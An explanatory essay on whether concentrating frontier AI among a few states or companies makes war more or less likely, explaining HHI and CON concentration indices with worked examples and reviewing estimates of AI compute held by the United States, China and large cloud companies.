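# Does concentrating frontier AI in a few hands make the world more or less stable?

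## What the question asks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write, program, interpret images and operate a computer, whereas older AI did one job, such as ranking search results. A few companies in the United States and China make most frontier systems. Political scientists have long argued over whether the world is safer when one or two states hold most of the power or when several hold similar amounts, and that argument now extends to AI. Concentration here means how unevenly frontier AI is divided among a specified set of actors. If frontier AI becomes a large part of what makes a state strong, its concentration may change how likely states are to fight, coerce one another or end up in a crisis by accident.

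Building a frontier system takes compute, talent and, increasingly, earlier models. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, and the processing power they supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the first stage of training as weeks or months of work for tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Specialised staff choose and clean the data, refine the model after that first stage, and write the software that lets it act on a computer. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers also use earlier models to generate training material for later ones.

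None of these is much use without the others. A government can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published), but it still needs compute to run the model at scale. Recent systems need more compute than earlier ones because they get better answers by computing for longer on each question. A government with plenty of chips but no experienced researchers can run other people's systems, though it will struggle to build a leading one.

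Followers can partly get around the barrier through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have refined highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it can bring a follower closer for little money. A country's share of the world's chips is therefore a poor guide to how many months ahead it is.

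### Whose hands

"A few hands" can mean two states, a handful of companies, or a few people inside either. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts states and calls the AI world bipolar. Polarity is the number of leading powers in the international system, which can be unipolar (one), bipolar (two) or multipolar (more). It doesn't measure the gap between those powers, so Segal's label is bipolar even though his figures give the United States about five times China's share of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025. Polarity in AI can also differ from polarity in general, where scholars dispute whether the present system has one pole, two or several. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, expects defence spending and the wish for self-reliance to push AI towards a more multipolar and fragmented market, though it calls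 its projections speculative.

Counting companies gives a different result. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, complained in November 2026 that five technology companies own more than 70 per cent of global AI computing capacity, according to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way*. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) puts the model developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. Most of the funding was private. Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

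Some writers worry about power falling to individuals. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* lists several groups in whose hands AI could concentrate power: a small group that stages a coup with AI's help, the owners of capital, or the citizens or rulers of one dominant country. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) gives a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. For this estimate, which is based largely on what the author calls gut estimates, nonplus assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in every field) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only a company leader contribute about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would first have to get past its own government.

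Whether frontier AI counts as concentrated can depend on whether we compare companies or countries. If five American companies of equal size owned all of it, ownership would be split evenly among the companies but concentrated entirely in one country.

A state may not be able to use what its companies own. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a 2026 paper on how a leading state might reassure its rivals, points out that Washington can buy strategic capabilities from firms that stay independent, and cites the military contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won, with a ceiling of $200 million. But such deals can go wrong, as when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons and designated the company a supply-chain risk. States are the natural unit to start from because the outcome at issue is war between them. Companies and their leaders matter to the extent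 that they increase what a state can do or withhold capabilities from it.

### Three senses of stability

The plainest meaning of stability is the absence of major war. Historians can count the years in which the leading states did not fight each other, and most statistical studies of war use some version of this count.

Crisis stability is narrower. By the economist Thomas Schelling's classic definition, a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. In the early 1950s the United States kept its bombers on a few crowded airfields, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them, and some of the proposed remedies involved launching the bombers early. No war followed, but the arrangement made it advantageous to act quickly. Crisis stability depends on the forces and how much time their owners have to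 decide, so a year without war is only weak evidence of it.

Political scientists also call a distribution of power stable when it lasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the view that AI could at some point let the leader turn its advantage into lasting global dominance. Such a world would be extremely stable in this sense, whether or not anyone wanted to live in it.

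The period after the Cold War was stable in one of these senses but not in another. The United States had no equal and fought no war against another major power, so the period was stable if only great-power wars count. It was not stable for countries such as Iraq and Serbia, which were among the far weaker opponents the United States fought. By the political scientist Nuno Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's total time at war. Experts still disagree about durability. Some hold that American primacy was already fading by 2011, and others that it continued into the 2020s.

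From here on, "stability" on its own means a low risk of war or dangerous crisis between major powers. This excludes the coercion of weak states, which needs separate attention because a dominant AI power could do a great deal of it without fighting a rival. Governments also differ in how they use the term "strategic stability". American officials usually use it to refer to the incentive to strike first, Russian officials switch between narrow and broad meanings, and China has at times denied that the term applies to it.

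### From AI holdings to the risk of war

The view that concentrated AI affects stability combines three claims: that having AI gives a state power, that the distribution of this power changes how states bargain, and that this change in bargaining alters the risk of war. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

A state has power over another when it can get that state to act as it wishes, and a data centre does not confer this by itself. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) draws a comparison with air forces, where a country that can field only a few of the latest aircraft will fare worse than one that matches them and also has breadth and long experience in building and flying. The paper proposes to score AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, in a similar way. Its measures are notional, however, and do not show how much power a given score would bring. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum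 and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong.

Analysts disagree about how much power advanced AI could give those who control it. Some fear that it could cancel a nuclear deterrent by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defences that let nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and that these countermeasures would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead. The useful evidence comes from earlier leads in decisive technologies and from how armies and intelligence services now use AI.

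Suppose AI does give power. What a state can demand in a negotiation, and what the other side will concede, depends on what each expects to happen if the talks fail. Researchers can use formal theory to work out what sensible governments would do as the balance of power changes, and they can use games and experiments to vary the balance and watch what people choose. What states believe about the balance matters as much as the AI they have. Rendall and colleagues describe two states that judge the AI balance differently and go to war, each thinking it will win. They also describe a state that enters a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. Real-world conduct is evidence too. Semafor reports that European officials fear dependence on the two superpowers, and researchers can observe what Europe gives up or spends because of that fear.

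The long statistical record of past wars bears on the last step, from bargaining to war. But statistical studies tend to compare the distribution of power with the frequency of war, without observing the bargaining in between. Many also measure power in soldiers, industrial output and population, so they cannot show whether AI should count as well. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) illustrates how far such evidence goes. Arms races are most dangerous inside an existing rivalry, where they are associated with a markedly higher probability of war, and the American–Chinese competition is such a rivalry. Yet the paper calls it "genuinely open" whether the faster spread of AI, which it considers close to certain, raises the chance of a great-power war.

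Someone can find each of the three steps plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because the whole claim can be much less likely than any single step. To take illustrative numbers, someone who gives each step a 70 per cent chance, and treats the steps as independent, should give the whole chain about 34 per cent.

Some of AI's effects on war do not come from its concentration. Chinese researchers quoted by Semafor warn that AI speeds up decisions and has "reduced the scope for diplomacy". That is a reason to worry about military AI, but it would still be one, and might be a stronger one, if fifty states had identical systems. An argument about concentration has to show that the danger changes when fewer actors control the same amount of AI.

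### The main positions

Those who expect concentration to restrain conflict reason that challenging a clear leader is hopeless. William Wohlforth argued that because no state was strong enough to contest American primacy, the major powers competed less for first place and had less to fight over. Applied to AI, his argument implies that followers would accommodate a leader far ahead of them. Its supporters can add that two or three AI powers could agree on limits more easily than twenty.

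Others expect concentration to provoke weaker states, which cannot rely on the leader's good intentions and so look for ways to catch up, combine against it or stop it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips with built-in controls, warns that a state racing ahead in AI could drive its rivals to take destabilising military action before it consolidates its power.

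A third position holds that the level of concentration matters less than how fast it changes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an early lead helps its holder build better AI sooner, which shifts the balance of power faster than anyone can adjust and may stop existing deterrents, including nuclear ones, from working. On this view, an unequal distribution that everyone has adjusted to would be safer than an equal one that is changing quickly.

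These positions give different forecasts, so evidence can help decide between them. If one state held three quarters of the world's compute for thirty years with little change, the restraint and rate-of-change views would both predict calm, while the provocation view would predict constant efforts to undermine the leader. If two equal AI powers kept nearly constant shares, only the restraint view would predict instability. The multipolar market that Chatham House foresees would be stabilising under the provocation view, but under the rate-of-change view, a rapid shift to it could be as risky as a leader rapidly pulling ahead.

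Frontier AI makes these views hard to tell apart, because the feedback that might give one state an overwhelming lead would also make that lead grow quickly. A rival that attacked then could be reacting to the size of the lead, its growth, or both.

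## How to build a share-based index of AI concentration

To separate the effect of a lead from the effect of its growth, a researcher needs a measure of the lead that is comparable across years. Economists who study monopoly and political scientists who study war build such measures from shares. They divide each actor's holding by the total, then combine the shares into one number.

The best-known result is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares:

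HHI = S₁² + S₂² + … + S_N²

Here S₁ is the first actor's share, written as a fraction, and N is the number of actors. Suppose states A, B and C hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of all AI compute. The HHI is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If one state held all the compute, the HHI would be 1. If two of the world's AI chips are picked at random, the HHI is very nearly the probability that the same state holds both. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of actors, which is the number of equal-sized states that would produce the same HHI. In this example it is about 2.2.

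Squaring gives the large holders the most weight, so C's 10 per cent adds only 0.01. The power of two is a convenient convention. In *A Generalized Index of Concentration*, Taagepera and Ray (1977) worked out a family of indices with other powers and found that as the power rises, the index comes to depend on the largest share alone.

News reports more often give the combined share of the largest few, like Volker Türk's figure of more than 70 per cent for five companies. The same combined share can fit very different HHIs. If five companies hold exactly 70 per cent in equal parts and many tiny owners hold the rest, the HHI is about 0.10 and the effective number of owners is about ten. If one of the five holds nearly all of the 70 per cent, the HHI is about 0.49 and the effective number is about two.

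War researchers mostly use a rescaled version called CON. In 1973 the political scientists Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, set out to compare the distribution of power among the major powers across the years 1816 to 1965, when the number of major powers moved between five and eight. The HHI made this awkward because its lowest possible value is 1/N. Three equal powers score 0.33 and ten equal powers score 0.10, although neither group contains any inequality. CON removes that floor:

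CON = √[(HHI − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

The index is the standard deviation of the shares (roughly, their typical distance from an equal split) divided by the largest standard deviation possible with N actors. For shares of 60, 30 and 10, the standard deviation is 20.5 percentage points. The maximum for three actors is 47.1, when one holds everything, so the index is 0.44.

With two actors, CON equals the difference between their shares. A score of 0.44 therefore represents the same concentration as a two-state world split 72 to 28. Taagepera and Ray recommend this comparison because people can picture it.

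### Who belongs in the count

Adding a fourth state, D, with no AI compute leaves the HHI at 0.46 but raises CON from 0.44 to 0.53, because the same holdings are now further from an equal split among the members. If we include all 193 members of the United Nations, 190 of which have no AI compute, CON reaches 0.68.

Ray and Singer wanted their index, CON, to rise when small members join a group. They imagine a state that has 90 per cent of the military aircraft in a group of three and keeps that share when two more states join. A fifth of the members then hold nearly all the aircraft, where a third did before, so in one sense inequality has grown. Ray and Singer concede that an economist may want the index to fall instead, since a new firm divides the market among more owners, however little it sells. In another of their examples, ten newcomers with 0.1 per cent each join five equal firms.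 The HHI falls from 0.200 to 0.196, while CON, by our calculation from the same shares, rises from 0 to 0.37.

An analyst can therefore raise CON just by listing more members. For shares of 45, 35 and 20 per cent, CON is 0.22 with three members and 0.45 if two members with no share are added. Taagepera and Ray noticed this problem but did not solve it. They ask whether Austria between 1939 and 1944 was a state with no power or not a state, and whether a workshop that makes five cars a year belongs to the car industry. An analyst measuring AI concentration must likewise decide whether to count a country whose government has bought one modest cluster of AI chips.

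The choice of which states to list should depend on the outcome under study. A study of war between major powers should include every state that could fight one, even a nuclear-armed state without frontier AI, which may have more reason than most to fear the leaders. Listing only states with AI holdings would leave that state out and lower CON, even though holdings had not become more equal. A study of coercion needs a much longer list, because almost any state can be coerced. The analyst should fix the list before calculating the index. If the list has to change later, the analyst should publish the HHI next to CON so that readers can see whether anyone's holdings changed.

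A single number also runs together two things that theories of war keep apart. Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, split concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them, and reported that the effect of each on war depends on the level of the other. The split follows from the algebra. If V is the standard deviation of the shares divided by the average share, then

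HHI = (1 + V²) / N

For A, B and C, V² is 0.38, and 1.38 divided by 3 gives 0.46 again. With two equal powers, V is zero, N is 2 and the HHI is 0.50. A world with one state at 68 per cent and three that split the rest evenly also has an HHI of 0.50, to two decimal places. The effective number of powers is two in both worlds, yet most scholars would call the first bipolar, and many would call the second unipolar. CON is 0 in the first world and 0.57 in the second, but it is also 0 for eight equal powers, so it cannot distinguish eight equal powers from two. Mansfield (1993), in *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power*, argued that concentration deserves attention as a feature distinct from polarity. An AI index that gives both N and CON lets readers check claims about either.

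### Shares of what, and held by whom

The formulas take the shares as given, and most of the room for disagreement lies in how analysts arrive at them.

Counting allies as one actor changes the index. If A and C are allies and we treat them as one actor, the split becomes 70 to 30 and the HHI rises from 0.46 to 0.58. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) score the United States both on its own and within a bloc of rich partners that they call the G7+. On their four-point scale for semiconductors, the United States alone gets 0.7 and China gets 0.6, while the bloc gets 3.2. The bloc's score is the right one if its members would act together in a crisis, but Goujon and colleagues note that the members differ in their posture towards China. Nobody can know beforehand whether they would act together, so a careful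 index should include both versions.

The figures differ even more when shares are counted by company. The five equal American companies imagined earlier give an HHI of 0.20 by company and 1 by country. If a court split each company into equal halves, the company figure would fall to 0.10 and the country figure would stay at 1.

The index also depends on whether holding a chip means hosting it, owning it or having the right to use it, so the HHI can change even if no chips move. Suppose the shares of 60, 30 and 10 describe where the data centres are. If companies from A own everything on C's territory, the shares by ownership are 70, 30 and 0, and the HHI is 0.58. If developers in B also rent a tenth of the world's compute from data centres in A, the shares by right of use are 50, 40 and 10, and the HHI is 0.42.

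These versions matter at different moments. B's developers can train models on rented chips in peacetime, but A can end the lease when relations sour. A host government can seize a foreign company's building, though it may then struggle to get spare parts and software updates. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that countries that build national data centres to escape American cloud companies usually end up relying on American chips instead. Rights of use can also disappear at short notice. *The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group study, recounts how the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to a model days after its public release, and how every customer lost access as a result. For a study of crises,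 I would not use only one column, because location and ownership both affect what a state could still run once its rivals turned hostile.

An index can measure the stock of installed chips or the flow of new ones. Suppose states A, B and C hold 60, 30 and 10 of the world's 100 units, and factories add 50 units a year, of which A gets 20, B gets 25 and C gets 5. B leads in flow, although A has twice B's stock. B would catch up with A in six years if nobody retired old chips, and sooner in practice because old chips lose their value. The flow therefore gives earlier warning of a shift in power, while the stock better measures what each state could use tomorrow. Lang and colleagues measure compute partly by existing data-centre capacity, which is a stock, whereas Goujon and colleagues rely mainly on shares of production, which is a flow.

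Electricity shares have to be adjusted for chip efficiency to reflect computing power. Suppose that the three states' AI data centres draw 50, 40 and 10 per cent of the electricity, and that B's chips need 2.5 times as much energy as the others' for the same work. After the adjustment, the shares are 66, 21 and 13 per cent, and the HHI rises from 0.42 to 0.49. The 2.5 ratio comes from Goujon and colleagues, who use it to compare Huawei's flagship system with one of Nvidia's. Applying it reduces their projection of the data centre capacity that China's spare electricity could power in 2030 from 280 gigawatts to the equivalent of about 110.

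### Models and talent

Chips can be added up to a total but models can't, so it is not obvious how to define a state's share of them. In a count of notable models, ten mediocre systems outweigh one that leads the field. Benchmark scores are worse suited to shares, since the zero on most such scales is arbitrary. If state A's best model scores 150 and state B's scores 140, A's "share" is 52 per cent. Subtracting 130 from both scores raises A's share to 67 per cent, though the models are the same. Counting only models within, say, six months of the best avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the cut-off. Shares of actual use are well defined, but they reflect price and marketing as well as ability.

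When a developer in B publishes an open-weight model, A and C can run it too, so B's share of authorship exceeds its share of control. Goujon and colleagues address this by combining capability benchmarks with shares of open-weight downloads, crediting each download to the country where the developer has its headquarters. That measures B's influence over what others use, but not what B could deny them, because nobody can recall a downloaded file.

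An index can assign AI researchers to countries by citizenship, place of training or current employer. Lang and colleagues use the employer. They count the top 2,000 AI researchers by the institutions named on their publications, and they also count the top 300 institutions and the people in each country with AI job titles on LinkedIn. The employer is a sensible choice for measuring present capability, but a researcher who works in country A and holds country B's passport might go home in a crisis, or A might send her home. The LinkedIn count also depends on how many of a country's engineers use the site. And a head count gives a newly hired engineer the same weight as one of the few people who have led the training of a frontier model.

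### Combining the layers

War researchers had the same problem measuring national power and settled on averaging several indicators. Their standard measure, the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), appears in Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset that covers every year from 1816 to 2022. The index uses six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each year, researchers calculate a state's share of the total across all states on each indicator, then average the six shares. A state with shares of 20, 10, 15, 5, 6 and 4 per cent would score 0.10. To get CON for the major powers, they recalculate those powers' shares as fractions of the group's total and put them into Ray and Singer's formula.

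The same recipe works for AI. Here are the three states with invented shares in three layers, in per cent.

| Layer | A | B | C | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0.460 |
| Models | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.455 |
| Talent | 35 | 45 | 20 | 0.365 |
| Average of the three | 48 | 40 | 12 | 0.407 |

The composite HHI of 0.41 is lower than the 0.43 mean of the three separate HHIs because A leads in compute and B leads in talent, and averaging the shares partly cancels those leads. Averaging is reasonable if strength in one layer can make up for a shortage in another. If A led in talent instead of B, by the same margin, the composite HHI would be higher, although each layer's own HHI would be unchanged.

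According to the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Phil Arena complains that CINC gives too much weight to raw materials and no weight to the quality of armed forces, so it ranked China above the United States when few observers would have. An AI index that counted chips without adjusting for their quality would invite the same complaint.

Averaging also assumes that the layers can replace one another at a constant rate, so that an extra point of talent always makes up for a missing point of compute. That may be roughly true for small changes, but it fails badly when a layer falls to zero. If A takes over all of B's compute, the compute shares become 90, 0 and 10, and the averages become 58, 30 and 12. B would still have almost a third of the world's AI power by this measure, although it could not run a single model.

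A geometric mean makes every layer necessary, so a state with no share of one layer scores zero. The analyst multiplies a state's three shares, takes the cube root, and rescales the results to total 100 per cent. With the shares in the table, using this mean makes little difference. The result is 49, 41 and 10, with an HHI of 0.42. After B loses its compute, the result is 84, 0 and 16, and the HHI rises to 0.74.

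The geometric mean overcorrects. B still has its engineers and trained models, and it might rent compute from C, so it's odd to rank it level with a state that never had any AI. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If B turned out to have kept 1 per cent of the world's compute, its combined share would rise from zero to 17 per cent. The whole index therefore depends on the figures for small and secretive holders, which are the least reliable.

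### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a supply that others need and that one state or company can cut off. It can matter far more than its size suggests, so composite scores tend to hide it. In Goujon and colleagues' data, for example, the G7+ bloc makes all of the world's lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto chips, and scores the maximum of 4.0 for them. They average that score with those for nine other kinds of chipmaking equipment to get 3.5, then average the equipment score with scores for materials and three kinds of chips to get 3.2. A reader who saw only the 3.2 would correctly conclude that the bloc is strong in semiconductors, but would not learn that it could stop any rival from buying a tool the rival can't get elsewhere.

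Germanium, a by-product of zinc production, is a smaller example. The world produces very little of it, but it is needed to make optical fibre. If weighted by value, it would barely affect any average. Yet China, which produces about 79 per cent of it according to Goujon and colleagues, could slow data-centre construction by withholding it.

No choice of weights fixes this. If the index gave germanium enough weight to reflect the effect of a cut-off, it would overstate germanium's importance in every year without a cut-off. A geometric mean would also fail, because it would give a score of zero to any state that makes no lithography machines, even one that can buy as many as it wants. Only the suppliers' decisions determine whether low production means low access.

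It is better to list chokepoints separately than to include them in the average. For each one, a reader needs the largest supplier's share, whether a substitute exists, how much stock the buyers hold and how long a replacement would take. Replacement time may matter most, because a supplier that would take years to replace has far more leverage than one whose customers could switch in a few months. Goujon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open. A list can also show that two states hold chokepoints against each other, which a composite share cannot.

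### How existing AI indices work

Goujon and colleagues' index is the closest published one to the method described here. They divide the technology into eight layers, from raw materials to applications, and convert each of two blocs' share of supply into a score from 0 ("dependent") to 4 ("dominant"), so that 98 per cent becomes 3.9. They assign supply by place of manufacture where they can, and otherwise by the company's headquarters. For some products they also include a bloc's share of world demand or its technical ability. They then use simple averages to combine product scores into layer scores. They do not calculate an HHI or CON, which would also need the share of everyone outside the two blocs.

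Lang and colleagues score countries on 19 indicators under six headings: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. For nearly every indicator, the highest country gets 1 and the others are scored as a fraction of its value. The score for a heading is usually a plain average, though for data they multiply the number of mobile-broadband subscriptions by a measure of how affordable they are. Scaling to the leader unintentionally gives an evenly spread layer more weight than a concentrated one. In the invented example, compute shares of 60, 30 and 10 become 1, 0.5 and 0.17, which sum to 1.7, while talent shares of 35, 45 and 20 become 0.78, 1 and 0.44, which sum to 2.2.

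One of their indicators shows how a scoring rule can understate a barrier. Countries with no formal restrictions on buying leading AI chips score 1, and those under export controls score 0.75 or 0.5. Even a country under the tightest controls therefore scores 0.5 for access, which is then averaged with its data-centre capacity.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is broader. It compares 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, with weights set by a panel of experts. Users can also set their own weights, which Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* describes as unique among national AI indices. The tool is meant to measure how active a country's AI sector is, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the country could deny AI to anyone.

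The CNAS index counted 185 projects in its August 2026 update, each of which had to have government backing, material public money and an explicit link to national interests. This kind of count is useful for showing how many governments are pursuing such projects and who their suppliers are. It can't be used to calculate shares of AI capacity, because a university cluster and a multi-billion-dollar data centre each count as one project. CNAS also adds up the money, but it warns that the totals mix announced plans, signed contracts and funds already spent.

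### Tests an index should pass

Changing the weights tests how much the results depend on them. If compute counts for half of the invented index and the other layers for a quarter each, the shares are 51, 38 and 11 per cent and the HHI is 0.42. With half the weight on talent, they are 45, 41 and 14 per cent and the HHI is 0.39, so concentration is not very sensitive to the weights in this example. The ranking is more sensitive in principle, but B overtakes A only if talent has more than 64 per cent of the weight, with the rest split evenly, and few people would defend that weighting. An index whose leader changed after a small adjustment would deserve much less trust. Stanford's adjustable weights let readers try this, though they also let advocates choose weights that suit their case.

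Other choices besides the weights can also change the result. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, shows that the same capability data support one theory of war when the conflict records include which state started each fight, and the rival theory when they include only that a fight began. Anyone who publishes an AI index should likewise recalculate it by location and by ownership, and with and without the allied blocs.

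Errors in the data also make the index uncertain. If A's true share of compute could be five points higher or lower than 60, with B's share making up the difference, the HHI lies between 0.435 and 0.495. We could not then tell whether a reported rise from 0.46 to 0.48 was real. Errors can also be large. Correlates of War once had a mistyped figure for the number of Russian military personnel in 2000, and correcting that one entry lowered Russia's CINC score from 0.11 to 0.05. No internationally comparable figures for AI data-centre capacity are public, so Lang and colleagues use total data-centre capacity, much of which is not used for AI.

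The hardest test of an index is whether it predicts anything beyond its own inputs. The textbook chapter describes a measure of power by Carroll and Kenkel that passes the six CINC components to a set of statistical models trained to predict the winners of past disputes. The weights come from that training rather than from the researchers' judgment. The measure defines state A's power over state B as the probability that A would win a dispute, so anyone can see when its predictions are wrong.

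AI has no comparable record of contests between states. Researchers could still test whether an index built on this year's data predicts how many months a follower will need to match next year's best model, or how well a state keeps building AI after a supplier cuts it off. The index must not already include the outcome it is tested against. Lang and colleagues include the capability of each country's frontier models in their index, so its agreement with next year's model rankings would prove little. Even a good forecast of model quality would not show whether AI gives a state power over others. If a composite index predicts no better than a simple measure, such as each state's share of compute, the simple measure is the better index.

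## Who holds compute, models and talent now

### Compute by country

By a widely quoted estimate, the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimate to argue that mid-sized countries should build frontier models together. The paper cites Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, whose figures describe the performance of large chip clusters in May 2025. These figures match the fivefold American lead that Segal reported. If a single fourth actor holds the remaining 5 per cent, the HHI is 0.59, CON is 0.67 and the effective number is 1.7.

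Those clusters contained only a small part of the world's chips. Abecassis and colleagues' chart for October 2025 shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. (One H100-equivalent is the peak computing speed of an Nvidia H100, an AI chip launched in 2022.) These total about 1.4 million, but chipmakers had sold about 16 million worldwide by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The other nine-tenths may have been split quite differently among countries.

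China's share is especially doubtful. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The EU's 5 per cent is also doubtful, because the chart's third group includes Japan, Canada and Britain but leaves out most EU members.

In October 2026 Epoch AI released a wider count of AI compute, based on customs records and production data. According to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration is 0.56 if the rest of the world counts as one actor and 0.53 if it counts as many small ones. The older shares give 0.60 with the rest of the world as one actor.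 The index is lower in the newer count because the rest of the world has 18 per cent instead of 10, although the American lead over China is wider, at seven to one. The two counts use different methods, so the differences between them should not be read as a trend.

In the newer dataset, the American share of new compute has risen since 2024. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The square of the American share, which makes up most of the HHI, therefore rose from about 0.4 to 0.6.

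New purchases can quickly change a country's share of the world's AI compute. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, the latest twelve months of sales make up about 60 per cent of all the AI compute ever sold. A country that held 15 per cent of the total and bought nothing for a year would end up with about 6 per cent.

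### How much China has

Estimates of China's AI compute differ by a factor of almost three. At the low end, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. That estimate excludes smuggled chips, compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from makers other than Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Four of the excluded Chinese makers supplied 19 per cent of the accelerators sold in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher IDC, reported in Impacto Castex's *Nvidia cae al 34% del mercado de chips de IA en China*.

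Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It separately estimated how many chips were diverted from the legal supply chain and how many reached buyers in China, then compared the two. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

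At the high end, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access to reach about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That would be about 14 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A companion ChinaTalk analysis also reached 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI work requires, but this agreement is weak confirmation because the second figure depends on an assumed rate of use. The analysis finds a need for only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that a fifth of the fleet is running at any moment. The author considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

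The HHI is a poor guide to how much this uncertainty matters. Raising China's share from 5 to 14 per cent adds less than 0.02 to China's term in the index, but it nearly triples the compute available to America's main rival. Some of that compute is also easy to lose. Miller's *The chip war's next battleground* reports that Washington sharply restricted China's access to overseas data centres in November 2026.

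Even with perfect records, China's share of compute would depend on how compute is measured. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but gets a higher share, about 11 per cent, by measuring electrical power instead of computing speed, because China's chips do less work per watt. Measuring how many AI agents the chips could serve at once would probably lower China's share, because that measure gives more weight to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Nvidia may not legally sell the main Blackwell models to China. Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of world capacity on that measure in mid-2026, compared with 50 per cent of peak speed, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch's work.

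### Compute by company

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. An article on longform.social gives Epoch's figures for the others as just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. The five companies contribute 0.12 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of every owner's squared share. They would contribute 0.10 if they divided their combined compute equally. If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the full index is between 0.12 and 0.14.

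| What is counted | Largest holder | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters by country, May 2025 | United States, 75% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Chips supplied by country, 2022 to mid-2026 | United States, 72% | 0.53–0.56 | 1.8–1.9 |
| Chips owned by company, end of 2025 | Google, 25% | 0.12–0.14 | 7–8 |
| Chips used by five leading developers, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 28% of the five's total | 0.22 | 4.5 |

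Compute looks much more concentrated by country than by company because all five big owners are American. If two chips are picked at random, weighted by computing power, there is about a 12 per cent chance that the same one of these companies owns both, and about a 50 per cent chance that both belong to the group. In three-quarters of the pairs that belong to the group, the two chips have different owners, such as Google and Microsoft, so they match by country but not by company.

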